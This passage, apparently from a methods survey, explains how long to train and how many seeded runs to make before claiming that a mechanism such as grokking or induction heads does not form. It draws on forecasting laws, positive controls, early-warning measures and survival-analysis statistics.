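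In the opposite experiment, they began with an image classifier whose training varied little between seeds. They removed its batch normalization, which has a similar stabilizing effect, and its shortcut connections, which carry information past some layers. The runs then took either a fast route, averaging 3,530 steps, or a slow one, averaging 7,260. Sensitivity to the seed thus depends on the architecture and optimizer as well as the task. When some seeds fail, a more stable version of the setup can therefore serve as a positive control, but its success does not show that the original setup would have succeeded with more time.

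Optimizer instability may also cause variation between runs. Ootani cites Thilak and colleagues (2022), who linked grokking to sudden instabilities they called slingshots. AdamW still takes fairly large steps when gradients are tiny, as they are after memorization, so it can overshoot and move the weights a long way. If such a jump triggers generalization, small differences between runs could change when it happens. Ootani did not test whether slingshots caused the changes between success and failure.

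Limited precision can also stop a network from learning. Ootani cites Prieto and colleagues (2025), who found that networks trained without regularization can suffer softmax collapse, a numerical failure that prevents grokking. The softmax function converts a network's scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose the correct answer's score is 17 higher than every other score. If the correct answer's term in the sum is scaled to 1, each wrong answer adds e^(−17), or about 0.00000004. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 plus this amount rounds to 1. The correct answer then has a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0, so training no longer pushes its score up. If this happens for most of the training examples and there is no weight decay, the network can stall.

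A longer run would not help a network in softmax collapse, so a null result without weight decay calls for checking whether the training loss has reached exactly zero. Another test is to repeat the run in 64-bit arithmetic, where the correct logit must lead the others by about 37 before the loss rounds to zero. Prieto and colleagues also remedied the collapse with a more numerically stable version of softmax. Softmax collapse probably doesn't explain Ootani's results, because it suppresses grokking, whereas changing the thread count and processor helped about as many seeds as it harmed.

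### Results with two peaks

An abrupt transition can turn a smooth spread in timing into two separate groups of results. Suppose ten runs jump from 10% to 100% accuracy, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000 and so on up to step 100,000. A researcher who stops them all at step 45,000 finds four runs at 100% and six at 10%. The mean accuracy is 46%, but no run is near it. By step 100,000, all ten have reached 100%.

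Two peaks in accuracy across seeds are therefore not enough to show that some seeds can learn the task and others cannot. Each run's accuracy, or at least the share of runs that succeeded, is more informative than a mean and standard deviation, which would hide the two groups.

Ootani found that training runs on *ab* + *cd* and similar tasks tended to finish with accuracy either near chance or near 100%. A larger training set mainly increased the number of runs that finished near 100%.

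The runs divided less clearly on the simpler addition task. With no weight decay, 20% of the runs grokked, and the mean of the best accuracies was 42%. If the successful runs had all reached 100% and the others had stayed at the chance level of 10%, the mean would have been 28%, so some runs must have reached intermediate accuracies. Ootani's measure probably exaggerates this, because it takes the best of many checks on about 20 examples, and a guessing network will sometimes score well above 10%.

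### Seeds in language models

Large language models are expensive to train, so most are trained with only one seed. The main public exception is the PolyPythias collection, for which van der Wal and colleagues added 45 training runs to the five original ones. The new seeds change both the initial weights and the order of the training data. They compared performance on standard tasks, internal representations and how the weights changed during training, and concluded that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

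That conclusion does not establish how much the onset of a particular mechanism varies. Two models can finish with similar scores even if one formed its induction heads much later, because most of training happens after the heads form. The exceptions also matter more than the typical run for a claim that a mechanism is absent, because a single trained model could be one of them.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what PolyPythias can show about timing. Chen and colleagues found that induction heads begin to appear in small Pythia models around step 1,450, which falls between the public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. If the onset varied by 10% between seeds, it would still fall between those two checkpoints in every run, so the checkpoints would not show the variation.

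If one seed formed induction heads much later than the others, its checkpoint at step 2,000 would still lack them. A researcher who finds no induction heads in one Pythia model at that step can run the same test on the other nine seeds of that size without training anything. If the test finds heads in those nine, the detector works and the settings allow the heads to form, so the next step is to examine the unusual run's later checkpoints.

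## Choosing how long to train before calling a mechanism absent

A network that seems unable to grok may only need more training. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held a small network's weight norm 30% above the value at which it normally groks. They had earlier stopped such runs at step 20,000, seen no grokking and concluded that a high norm prevents it. With a limit of 30,000 steps, between 12 and 16 of the 16 seeds grokked, depending on the learning rate. With a limit of 160,000 steps, all 12 seeds they ran grokked, the slowest in under 47,000 steps.

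The preprint says that no seed grokked before step 20,000. That can be true only at the lower learning rates, because the median grokking times at the two highest rates were 19,501 and 16,893 steps. At the lowest rate the median was about 28,000 steps, so stopping at 20,000 made grokking look impossible when it was only delayed.

### The norm clamp

Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on addition modulo 59, using 40% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1. When the network trained freely, its weight norm rose during memorization and then fell, and held-out accuracy passed 90% when the norm reached about 54.6. To clamp the norm, they let the network memorize and then multiplied all its weights by a common factor after every step, which kept the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of 54.6. This clamp fixes the overall size of the weights but lets training change their proportions.

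They also clamped a one-layer attention model, whose norm at grokking was about 37. The table gives median grokking times, with the MLP trained at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Norm as a multiple of its usual value at grokking (ρ) | MLP | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | |

The last MLP figure is slightly too low, because some seeds had not grokked when the runs ended. Over most of the range, the grokking time follows an exponential law:

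*T*(ρ) = *T*(1) × e^(α(ρ − 1))

For the MLP, α is about 7.5, so holding the norm another 10 percentage points higher roughly doubles the grokking time. The same α fits four moduli from 41 to 71. For the attention model, α is about 15.5, and the same increase in the norm multiplies the grokking time by 4.7.

At high norms, the wait grows more slowly than an exponential. At ρ = 1.30, an exponential fitted to the three lower settings predicts about 39,000 steps for the MLP, and the measured time was about 0.7 times that. At a modulus of 41, it predicts about 100,000 steps, but the network took 39,000. Extrapolating the exponential therefore overestimates the wait, which wastes computing time but does not lead to a mechanism being falsely reported absent.

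Using a law from another architecture is more dangerous. Suppose someone had measured the attention model's grokking time at ρ = 1 and used the MLP's α to predict it at ρ = 1.15. The prediction would have been about 20,000 steps, so a limit of 30,000 would have seemed generous. At step 30,000 the model's accuracy had levelled off below 90% and it looked unable to grok, but it grokked at around step 74,000.

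The clamp itself does not seem to cause the delay. At ρ = 1, the researchers rescaled the weights in the same way after every step, and the network grokked at about its normal time. The delay also requires the norm to stay high. When they rescaled the weights once and then let them change freely, the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal because the norm soon returned to its usual course. This may explain why a single 10% cut made no clear difference in the group's May preprint.

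The law applies only where the weight norm sets the size of the network's outputs. Layer normalization removes that dependence. In an attention model that used it, clamping any one group of weights increased the grokking time by a factor of about two at most. On sparse parity, the high-norm runs behaved like ordinary runs with weak weight decay, so the clamp added no separate delay. The finding also comes from the same small group of researchers as the March and May preprints.

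It still weakens a conclusion from May, when Truong and colleagues took six failed runs with a frozen norm or no weight decay as confirmation that the norm must shrink. They stopped those runs at step 30,000, and the frozen norm was about 109, more than twice the norm at which the unfrozen networks generalized. The networks used layer normalization, so the exponential law can't reliably predict when they would grok. Since the unmodified runs grokked after 2,000 to 4,000 steps, the experiment shows that freezing the norm or removing weight decay delays grokking at least sevenfold, but not that either change prevents it.

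### Forecasting a slow run from fast ones

A training budget should be based on a forecast of when the mechanism would appear in that particular run. The most direct method is to train several configurations that grok quickly, fit a law to their grokking times and extrapolate it to the slow configuration. The architecture, optimizer, task and threshold should stay the same across these runs, because changing any of them can change the law.

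In the March weight-decay sweep by Truong and colleagues, a transformer took 2,100 steps on average to grok at a weight decay of 1.0, 3,150 at 0.5 and 4,900 at 0.3. A power law fitted to these three averages has an exponent of −0.70 and predicts about 10,200 steps at a weight decay of 0.1. The measured average was 12,700, or 1.24 times the prediction.

Treating memorization separately works better here. If weight decay (λ) affects only the delay after memorization, the grokking time should have the form

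*T* = *a* + *b*/λ

The same three points give *a* ≈ 840 and *b* ≈ 1,210. *a* is close to the roughly 800 steps these networks take to memorize. The forecast at a weight decay of 0.1 is 12,900 steps, within 2% of the measured average.

Both forms fit the fast runs well, but they agree much less when extrapolated to slower ones. At a weight decay of 0.01, the power law predicts about 51,000 steps and the second form about 121,000. Truong and colleagues stopped their runs at that setting after 15,000 steps, far short of both predictions. When plausible forms disagree, it is safer to train for the longer forecast before claiming that a mechanism is absent. Training one configuration of intermediate speed first also helps, because it shows which form is failing before the long run begins.

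### From a forecast to a budget

Even a good law's forecast is off by some factor, so the training budget has to be a multiple of the forecast. The best available estimate of that factor comes from Kataria's hold-out test, in which the runs at each value of a setting were predicted from the runs at all the other values. The errors below are ratios, so 1.5 means the forecast was 1.5 times too long or too short.

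| Setting left out | Median error | Error exceeded by one run in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1.43 | 2.48 |
| Data fraction | 1.48 | 2.65 |
| Learning rate | 1.58 | 2.94 |
| Weight decay | 1.51 | 3.36 |

A defensible minimum is therefore

training budget = 3.4 × forecast grokking time

For the transformer at a weight decay of 0.1, the forecast of 12,900 steps gives a training budget of about 44,000 steps. At a weight decay of 0.01, the forecast is longer and the budget rises to about 410,000 steps.

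If forecasts are too long about as often as they are too short, only about one in twenty runs that eventually grok would do so after this budget ends. The factor also covers ordinary variation between seeds, because Kataria trained each configuration with one seed and the forecast errors include that seed's effect.

There are two reasons to treat 3.4 as a minimum. Kataria's test covers only runs that grokked within the limit, so it leaves out the runs most likely to grok later than predicted. Many of the predictions were also interpolated between faster and slower configurations, whereas someone trying to show that a mechanism is absent usually has only faster configurations to predict from.

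A researcher can check the factor of 3.4 in a new setup by leaving out the slowest configuration that grokked and predicting its grokking time from the others. If it took five times as long as predicted, training the next configuration for 3.4 times its predicted time is not enough.

The factor of 3.4 comes from grokking, and there is no particular reason to use it for induction heads. In Pythia, the law based on batch and context size predicted a recognizable induction head three to four times too early, so a training budget based on that law would need to be multiplied by about 4 before any allowance for error. A small reference model is a better guide. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) supports using one, because in its analysis of Pythia all five cases changed abruptly at the same token count.

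### Forecasting from the moment of memorization

When there are no fast runs to learn from, the run itself can supply a forecast. In March, Truong and colleagues proposed a method that starts when training accuracy reaches 99%. It uses the squared norm at that moment, *V*, and then fits a curve of the form *Ar*^*t* + *C* to the squared norm over the next 50 to 100 steps. Here *r* is the factor by which the excess norm shrinks at each step, and *C* is the floor it approaches. The forecast delay is

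ln(*V*/*C*) / (1 − *r*)

They tested this on 60 seeds of a single configuration. The mean error was 34.6%, and every forecast was within a factor of two of the true delay. The forecast was too long in 57 of the 60 runs. They recommend continuing to train after memorization for 1.5 times the forecast delay, which averages about twice the true delay.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the true delay varied by only about 19% between seeds. Using the average delay from a few trained seeds to forecast the rest would have been off by roughly 15%. The fit also estimates the floor from very little of the curve. At the shrinkage rate Truong and colleagues measured, the squared norm covers only 13% of the distance to its floor in 100 steps.

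Under this method, a researcher stops a run or raises the weight decay if the squared norm at memorization is no more than twice the estimated floor, because the run will probably never grok. But in the group's own runs at a weight decay of 2, the squared norm was about the same at memorization as at the end of training, so following the rule would have meant stopping all ten, including the three that eventually grokked.

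The predictor in the May preprint needs two constants from a reference setting but is more accurate. Its mean error was 17.7%, rising to 18.0% when Truong and colleagues added MLPs. It rose to 23.3% when they also added other moduli and another task, with the largest errors at small moduli. All these figures come from runs that did grok, so they help estimate how long to wait but not whether waiting will help.

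A forecast from memorization is therefore a useful early estimate, but training for 1.5 times that estimate is not long enough to claim that a mechanism is absent in a new setup. If a forecast from other runs is also available, the training budget should be 3.4 times the longer of the two.

### Choosing a positive control

A broken experiment could also produce a long run without a transition. The held-out set might contain wrong labels, or the detector might be applied to the wrong layer. A positive control that uses the same code and test guards against such errors.

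The control should differ from the run under study as little as possible. For a network that fails to grok, a natural control is the same network trained on a larger fraction of the data or with moderately higher weight decay. If the control differs in architecture, task and optimizer at once, its success shows only that the detector can work in some setting.

The clamp experiment shows the value of a closely matched control. The run at ρ = 1 had the same initial weights, data and repeated rescaling as the slow runs and differed only in the norm. Because it grokked on time, Truong and colleagues could attribute the delay in the slow runs to the norm. A comparison with an unclamped network would not have ruled out the possibility that the rescaling had damaged training.

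The control's training history matters as much as its final success because it shows when the detector first responds, how high its score goes, and which other measurements change beforehand. Researchers should space the control's checkpoints in proportion to its shorter grokking time, so that they can compare it with the slow run at the same stage.

### Signs that a run is on its way

A run that reaches its limit without the transition may still contain signs that the transition is coming. The best example comes from two measurements that Nanda and colleagues made on their addition network. Excluded loss is the training loss with the circuit's frequencies removed, and restricted loss is the loss with only those frequencies kept.

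Excluded loss rose and restricted loss fell during the phase Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation. In the next phase, cleanup, weight decay removed the memorized solution, and held-out loss dropped suddenly.

These measurements show progress, but Nanda and colleagues say they have no threshold for predicting when the transition will happen. The measurements also depend on the frequencies the finished network uses, which are not known during an unfinished run. With a modulus of 113 there are only 56 distinct frequencies, so a researcher could remove each in turn and look for a few that the training loss depends on. When Nanda and colleagues did this on the finished network, removing any of the five key frequencies did clear damage, while removing any other did none. The method would need testing on a control to see whether it picks out the right frequencies early in training.

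Another option is to measure how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues did this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a few components hold most of the total. It can be computed without knowing the finished circuit, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, so someone relying on it would have missed most of the period in which the circuit was forming.

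Nanda and colleagues took the idea of hidden progress from Barak and colleagues (2022), who studied sparse parity. A network's accuracy on this task can stay at chance for a long time and then jump, as if a random search had finally succeeded. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, and that training gradually amplifies this signal before it shows in the loss or accuracy. They derived their measure of hidden progress from a mathematical analysis of how networks learn the task, so they did not need a fully trained network to define it.

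The weight norm is easier to measure than a circuit, and measuring it doesn't require a theory of how the network solves the task. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed, then more steeply during cleanup. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a different measure, argues that the norm usually shifts at or after the transition and is therefore of limited use as an early sign. Both accounts can be true if the slow early fall is hard to recognize without a reference and the obvious drop comes late.

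A positive control can provide that reference. In Truong and colleagues' MLP, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the data fraction rose from 0.30 to 0.65. With a weight decay of 3, it stayed within 1% of 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates. If a control groks at a norm of 55 and the slow run's norm has fallen from 80 to 65, the slow run is plausibly approaching grokking. The comparison requires the same weight decay and modulus, since both change the norm at grokking.

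Normalized networks also require care. In the attention model with layer normalization, the total norm at grokking varied by 15 to 17% with the data fraction. Only the norm of the final matrix, which produces the scores for each answer, stayed within 3 to 5%.

The shape of the curve can also indicate why a run is stuck. In May, Truong and colleagues suggested that a norm that falls steadily before the network has memorized points to too much weight decay, while a norm that doesn't fall at all points to too little. In the latter case, training longer is an alternative to increasing weight decay.

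However, a constant or rising norm does not rule out grokking. Truong and colleagues cite Golechha (2024), who found grokking on image and text data without weight decay as the norm increased. The norm is informative only where a control has shown that it falls before the mechanism appears.

A flat progress measure is evidence against a forming circuit only if the same measure moved in a control by a comparable stage of training. Suppose a control groks at step 10,000, and its excluded loss is flat at step 1,000 but has clearly risen by step 3,000. A slower run is forecast to grok at step 100,000. If its excluded loss is flat at step 10,000, that means little, because the control's was also flat a tenth of the way through. If it is still flat at step 100,000, the run has departed from the control's course, which is evidence that no circuit is forming. If the measure never moved in the control,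 a flat measure in the slower run isn't evidence either way.

A measure can also rise and fall before the transition. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) measured synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries together beyond what its members carry separately. In a small network with a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early, dropped and then rose again before the network generalized. Someone who stopped training during the drop might have concluded that the general solution had begun to form and then disappeared.

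### Early-warning measures and their errors

Several recent papers propose measures that should change before grokking in any task and that don't require analyzing the circuit. Such a measure can give a false alarm by changing in a run that never groks, or miss grokking by staying flat in a run that later groks.

Alarm thresholds should be low when the purpose is to rule a mechanism out. This produces more false alarms, but a false alarm only leads the researcher to train for longer than necessary, which is better than missing the mechanism and wrongly concluding that it is absent.

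*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports this trade-off for its alarm. Lower thresholds gave earlier warnings but more false alarms, while higher thresholds missed some transitions or detected them late. The test used new seeds, which is better than reusing the runs that shaped the method, but it included only five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. Even if an alarm caught all five, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%, and even if it never sounded in the other 12, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22% (upper 95% limits).

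The warning time can also be misleading, because it covers only the transitions that the alarm caught. An alarm that gives 5,000 steps' notice in two runs and misses the transition in three others still has a median warning time of 5,000 steps.

How an alarm is defined affects both false alarms and missed transitions. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the defect, a quantity that describes the local geometry of the loss landscape. The alarm sounds when the defect exceeds both 10 times its initial value and a fixed floor of 20. If the defect starts at 0.5, ten times that is only 5, so the floor prevents early noise from triggering the alarm. But in another architecture, the defect might stay below 20 even during a real transition, and the alarm would miss it.

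That paper goes beyond modular arithmetic to SCAN, where a network translates simple commands into action sequences, and Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. It counts a network as having grokked only when accuracy reaches 98% at three consecutive checks. This matters at high learning rates, where accuracy can briefly cross the threshold and then fall back.

The evidence for synergy is weaker. Clauw and colleagues found an early peak in synergy at weight decays of 0.1 and 2, where their networks grokked, and lower synergy at 10 and 50, where they did not. They trained five seeds per setting, reported no error rates, and called for more experiments and statistical tests. Weight decays of 10 and 50 are so strong that the networks may never have memorized their training data. Many measurements would distinguish such networks from ones that had memorized it, so this comparison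 does not test whether synergy can distinguish between two networks that have both memorized when only one will grok.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports that its own label-free spectral indicator did well in a first experiment but failed when its developers tried to confirm it. The paper criticizes earlier work by Hennick and Corlouer for proposing similar indicators across four kinds of transition without reporting warning times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler methods. It also notes that the law for batch and context size predicts the same emergence time for every seed of a configuration, so only measurements from the run itself can identify an unusually late seed.

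No early-warning measure is yet reliable enough to justify stopping a run before its full training budget. If a measure changes during training, that is a good reason to extend the run past its budget. A flat measure adds evidence that the mechanism is absent only if the same measure changed in the positive control.

### Mechanisms that form and then fade

A longer training run makes researchers less likely to miss a mechanism that forms late. But if they test only the final checkpoint, a longer run also gives a temporary mechanism more time to disappear before the test.

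In the 2023 experiments by Singh, Chan and colleagues, a network could answer using either the labelled examples in its context or associations between items and labels stored in its weights. The networks first learned to use the context and later came to rely on their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, with no sign that an ability was disappearing. Someone who examined only the end of training would have found a network that performed well but did not learn from context, and might have concluded that the architecture or the data had never produced that ability.

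*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes a similar replacement. Its transformers first approach a general method for fitting a line to the examples in the context, then shift to a solution specialized to the tasks in their training data. In both cases, a general mechanism forms early because it is quick to learn, and a specialized one replaces it because it eventually fits the training data better. A general mechanism is therefore most likely to fade when the training data repeat enough for the network to exploit their particular content.

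Grokking is usually more stable, because weight decay continues to favour the general solution once the network has found it. Truong and colleagues call grokking irreversible in their March preprint, but they followed the networks for only 5,000 steps afterward. That is less than three times the typical grokking time in those runs, which is too short to rule out a slow decline. Ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues predicted for small datasets, would also be a case of fading.

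To show that a mechanism never formed, researchers need measurements throughout training, at intervals shorter than the mechanism's likely lifetime. If each checkpoint's step number is 1.25 times the previous one, the next checkpoint after step 100,000 is at step 125,000, and a mechanism that lasts 20,000 steps could form and vanish between them. Researchers can fill these gaps by running the detector during training without saving the weights each time. They can also use the control to decide how often to measure, because it shows how long the mechanism lasts once it has formed.

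The result to report is then the highest score at any point in the run, along with the final score. If both are at the level of an untrained network, the mechanism probably did not form within the budget. A high peak and a low final score mean that it formed and faded. If a released model has no earlier checkpoints, only the final score can be measured. A low score is then evidence that the finished model lacks the mechanism, but the mechanism may have formed and faded during training.

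## Choosing how many runs to make

Even when training is long enough for a mechanism to develop, it can develop with some seeds and not others. Researchers therefore need several runs to claim that a configuration does not produce a mechanism, and the number depends on how rare a success they want to rule out.

### What a row of failures rules out

Let *q* be the formation rate, the share of runs of one configuration in which the mechanism appears within the budget. Each run misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent runs all miss it with probability

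(1 − *q*)^*n*

At a formation rate of 20%, three runs all fail 51% of the time and ten runs all fail 11% of the time. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

*q*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all without the mechanism | Upper limit on the formation rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |

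The last column is a shortcut, 3/*n*, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

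Three failures rule out so little that the successes after Ootani's failed three-seed trial should not have been a surprise.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of runs to plan for.

| Formation rate to exclude | Runs needed, all without the mechanism |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

Ruling out a rate half as high takes roughly twice as many runs, and no number of runs can rule out every rate above zero. A claim of absence should therefore state the upper limit on the rate. For example, ten runs that all fail justify the claim "forms in fewer than 26% of runs" but not "never forms."

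The limit applies only to the configuration the researcher ran. Ootani trained networks to compute *ab* + *c* with different moduli, using 30% of the 1,000 possible inputs. None of the ten seeds grokked with a modulus of 5, but all ten did with a modulus of 6. Ootani attributes this to 5 dividing the ten digits evenly, which gives the inputs extra structure. With 60% of the inputs, all ten seeds grokked at both moduli.

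The runs must also be independent. If they share a mislabelled test set, thirty failures are no more informative than one. If they all start from the same weights, such as Ootani's pretrained network, the result applies only to those weights, because the formation rate may differ for others.

### Detectors that miss some cases

The table assumes that the detector always finds a mechanism that is present. If it finds only a share *s* of them, a run tests positive with probability *qs*, and the upper limit on *q* becomes

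*q*_max = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *s*

If the detector finds 80% of cases, ten runs with no detections put the upper limit on the formation rate at 32% instead of 26%, and ruling out a rate of 20% takes 18 runs instead of 14.

The researcher has to estimate *s* from positive controls, so it is uncertain too. Suppose the detector finds the mechanism in all ten controls and in none of the ten runs under study. To be 95% confident overall, the researcher can allow each of the two estimates a 2.5% chance of error. Then *s* is at least 69%, based on the controls, and *qs* is at most 31%, based on the runs, so *q* is at most 45%. Five runs with a perfect detector would give the same limit if it found the mechanism in none of them.

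Even this is optimistic if the controls have stronger mechanisms than the runs under study would develop, because a detector that finds every strong induction head may still miss weak ones.

### Rare mechanisms and late ones

All of these limits concern formation by the step at which training stopped. If *T* is that step, the formation rate is a product:

*q* = *p* × *F*(*T*)

Here *p* is the share of runs that would form the mechanism if training continued indefinitely, and *F*(*T*) is the share of those runs that have formed it by step *T*. A claim that the mechanism never forms is about *p*, but a series of runs that haven't formed it by step *T* only puts an upper limit on the product *p* × *F*(*T*).

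Thirty failures show that the product is at most about 10%. The product would be 10% if only 10% of runs could ever form the mechanism (*p* = 10%) and all of those did so by step *T*. It would also be 10% if every run would eventually form the mechanism (*p* = 100%) but only 10% had done so by step *T*. Thirty failures are equally likely in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. More failed runs of the same length would lower the limit on the product but wouldn't resolve this ambiguity.

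To get a limit on *p*, the researcher has to divide by *F*(*T*), which must be estimated separately, such as with a forecast based on faster configurations. If *F*(*T*) is 90%, thirty failures limit *p* to 11%. If it is 50%, the limit is 19%, and if it is below 10%, the failures don't limit *p*.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with patients who stay free of a disease, since some are cured and others will relapse after the study ends. They use a mixture cure model, which has the same form as the product above. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, explain that a short study tends to overestimate the cured share because it counts patients who would relapse later as cured. They cite Maller and Zhou's condition that the longest possible follow-up be at least as long as the latest time an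 uncured patient can relapse. For training runs, the budget would have to exceed the latest onset among all runs that would ever form the mechanism.

When a few runs succeed, their timing makes *p* easier to estimate. Suppose three of ten runs form a mechanism within 50,000 steps. If all three did so between steps 8,000 and 10,000, the other seven have trained for at least 40,000 more steps without forming it, which suggests that *p* is near 30%. If all three did so after step 40,000, more runs would probably form it with further training.

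A long stretch without new successes can still mislead. *No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) simulated 5,000 patients in two groups, all of whom would eventually have the event, with a risk that rose and fell in waves. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, during a lull, about 55% of the patients seemed to be cured. Standard tests supported both the plateau and the conclusion that follow-up was long enough. When follow-up ended between times 6 and 7, during the next lull, only 25% were apparently cured, and the tests again detected no problem.

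Putter and Andersen concede that their risk curve looks contrived, but note that real studies produce similar steps when doctors examine patients only at fixed dates. Training runs have the same problem when checkpoints are far apart. A cyclical learning rate could also make onsets come in waves.

### Why extra seeds rarely replace longer runs

It may seem that a researcher with a short budget could make up for it with more seeds, since one of them might be early. Whether this works depends on how much the onset varies between seeds. The Weibull distribution, a standard model for waiting times, makes the calculation simple:

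*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−(*t*/*b*)^*k*)

The scale *b* sets the typical onset, and the shape *k* sets how closely the onsets cluster around it. In Kataria's repeated runs, the median coefficient of variation between seeds was 8%, which corresponds to a shape of about 15.

If every run eventually forms the mechanism, the probability that none of *n* runs has formed it by step *t* is

(e^(−(*t*/*b*)^*k*))^*n* = e^(−(*n*^(1/*k*) × *t*/*b*)^*k*)

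The time of the earliest of *n* runs follows the same Weibull formula, with all times divided by *n*^(1/*k*), where *k* is the shape. For ten runs and a shape of 15, the divisor is 10^(1/15), or 1.17. The earliest of ten runs comes only about 14% sooner than a single run, and the earliest of a hundred only about 26% sooner.

The next table shows how many runs a researcher needs for a 95% chance of seeing the mechanism at least once, assuming every run would eventually form it. The last column uses a shape parameter of about 2.85, which corresponds to a spread of 38%, the widest in the learning-rate sweep by Truong and colleagues.

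| Budget as a share of the median onset | Share of runs formed by then (spread of 8%) | Runs needed (spread of 8%) | Runs needed (spread of 38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | about 142,000 | 32 |
| 70% | 0.3% | 911 | 12 |
| 80% | 2.4% | 123 | 9 |
| 90% | 13% | 21 | 6 |
| 100% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 110% | 94% | 2 | 4 |

With a spread of 8%, stopping at 70% of the median onset would require 911 runs, compared with two at 110%, and about 290 times as much total computation. The exact figures depend on the Weibull model's assumptions about very early onsets, which five seeds per configuration can't test. But early onsets are even rarer under a lognormal distribution, another common choice, with about 4 runs in a million reaching onset by 70% of the median.

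Extra seeds are more useful near the boundary between settings that work and settings that fail, where the spread between seeds is wider. At a spread of 38%, the earliest of ten runs takes less than half as long as a single run. Some seeds near the boundary may also never succeed, and only more runs can show how many.

More seeds also can't correct a bad forecast. If the forecast onset is five times too early, it is too early for every seed, and all thirty runs will stop too soon. Training for 3.4 times the forecast onset leaves roughly a one-in-twenty chance of stopping too soon because of a bad forecast, and that chance is almost the same for thirty runs as for one. When computing time is limited, the researcher should therefore make the runs long enough first, then use the remaining time for more seeds.

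### Analysing runs that did not finish

Runs often stop at different steps, for instance when a researcher extends only some of them. A simple count of successes then mixes short and long runs. The Kaplan–Meier curve solves this by using each run for as long as it lasted. Kaplan and Meier (1958) showed in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* that the estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

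Suppose five runs stop at step 20,000, and two of them grok, at steps 12,000 and 18,000. Five more runs continue to step 60,000, and four of them grok, at steps 15,000, 25,000, 30,000 and 50,000. Each time a run groks, the method multiplies the estimated share of runs that have not yet grokked by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not grok at that step.

| Step | Runs still under observation | Runs that grok | Estimated share still waiting |
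|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 15,000 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 18,000 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 25,000 | 4 | 1 | 52.5% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 1 | 35% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 1 | 17.5% |

Three unfinished runs drop out of the calculation at step 20,000, so only four remain at step 25,000. An estimated 82.5% of runs grok by step 60,000, with a median onset at step 30,000. A simple count gives 60% because it treats the three unfinished runs as if they had trained to step 60,000 without grokking.

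The curve ends where the longest run ends. In an example from Kaplan and Meier, half the items in a sample fail within a day and the other half are still working after 1,000 days. The result to report is a 50% chance of surviving 1,000 days, not of lasting forever. Similarly, a researcher can report that an estimated 17.5% of runs had not grokked by step 60,000, but not that 17.5% cannot grok.

The method also assumes that runs that stopped early were as likely to grok as those that continued. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, warn that this assumption fails when patients leave a trial because their condition is worsening. It would also fail if a researcher stopped the runs that looked least promising, as Truong and colleagues' stopping rule recommends. The remaining runs would then be the better ones, so the curve would overestimate how many runs grok.

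Runs that become unstable need to be counted separately from unfinished runs, because a run whose weights have grown to infinity will not grok later. If five of ten runs diverge at step 1,000 and the other five grok by step 10,000, a Kaplan–Meier curve that treats the diverged runs as unfinished estimates that 100% of runs grok, when only half did. Putter and Andersen make the same objection to cancer studies that treat death from other causes as the end of observation. They recommend counting such events as separate outcomes.

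An accelerated failure time model can combine runs with different settings. It assumes that each setting multiplies the onset step by some factor, and it estimates these factors from both finished and unfinished runs. In the likelihood, a finished run contributes the probability of an onset at the observed step, and an unfinished run contributes the probability of an onset after its step limit.

Kataria fitted a Weibull model of this kind to the 356 runs that had not diverged, 59 of which were unfinished. The model correctly predicted which run would grok first in 71% of the pairs whose order was known, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of unfinished runs would have been 55 with an accuracy threshold of 85%, and 69 with a threshold of 99%.

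The fitted shape of 1.4 describes how onsets vary between runs. It can't show what happens within a run, so it doesn't support Kataria's interpretation that a network accelerates once its transition has begun. The shape was also fitted to all the configurations at once, with one run each, so it includes any error in how the model accounts for the settings. A shape of 1.4 corresponds to a spread of about 72%, nine times the typical spread between seeds.

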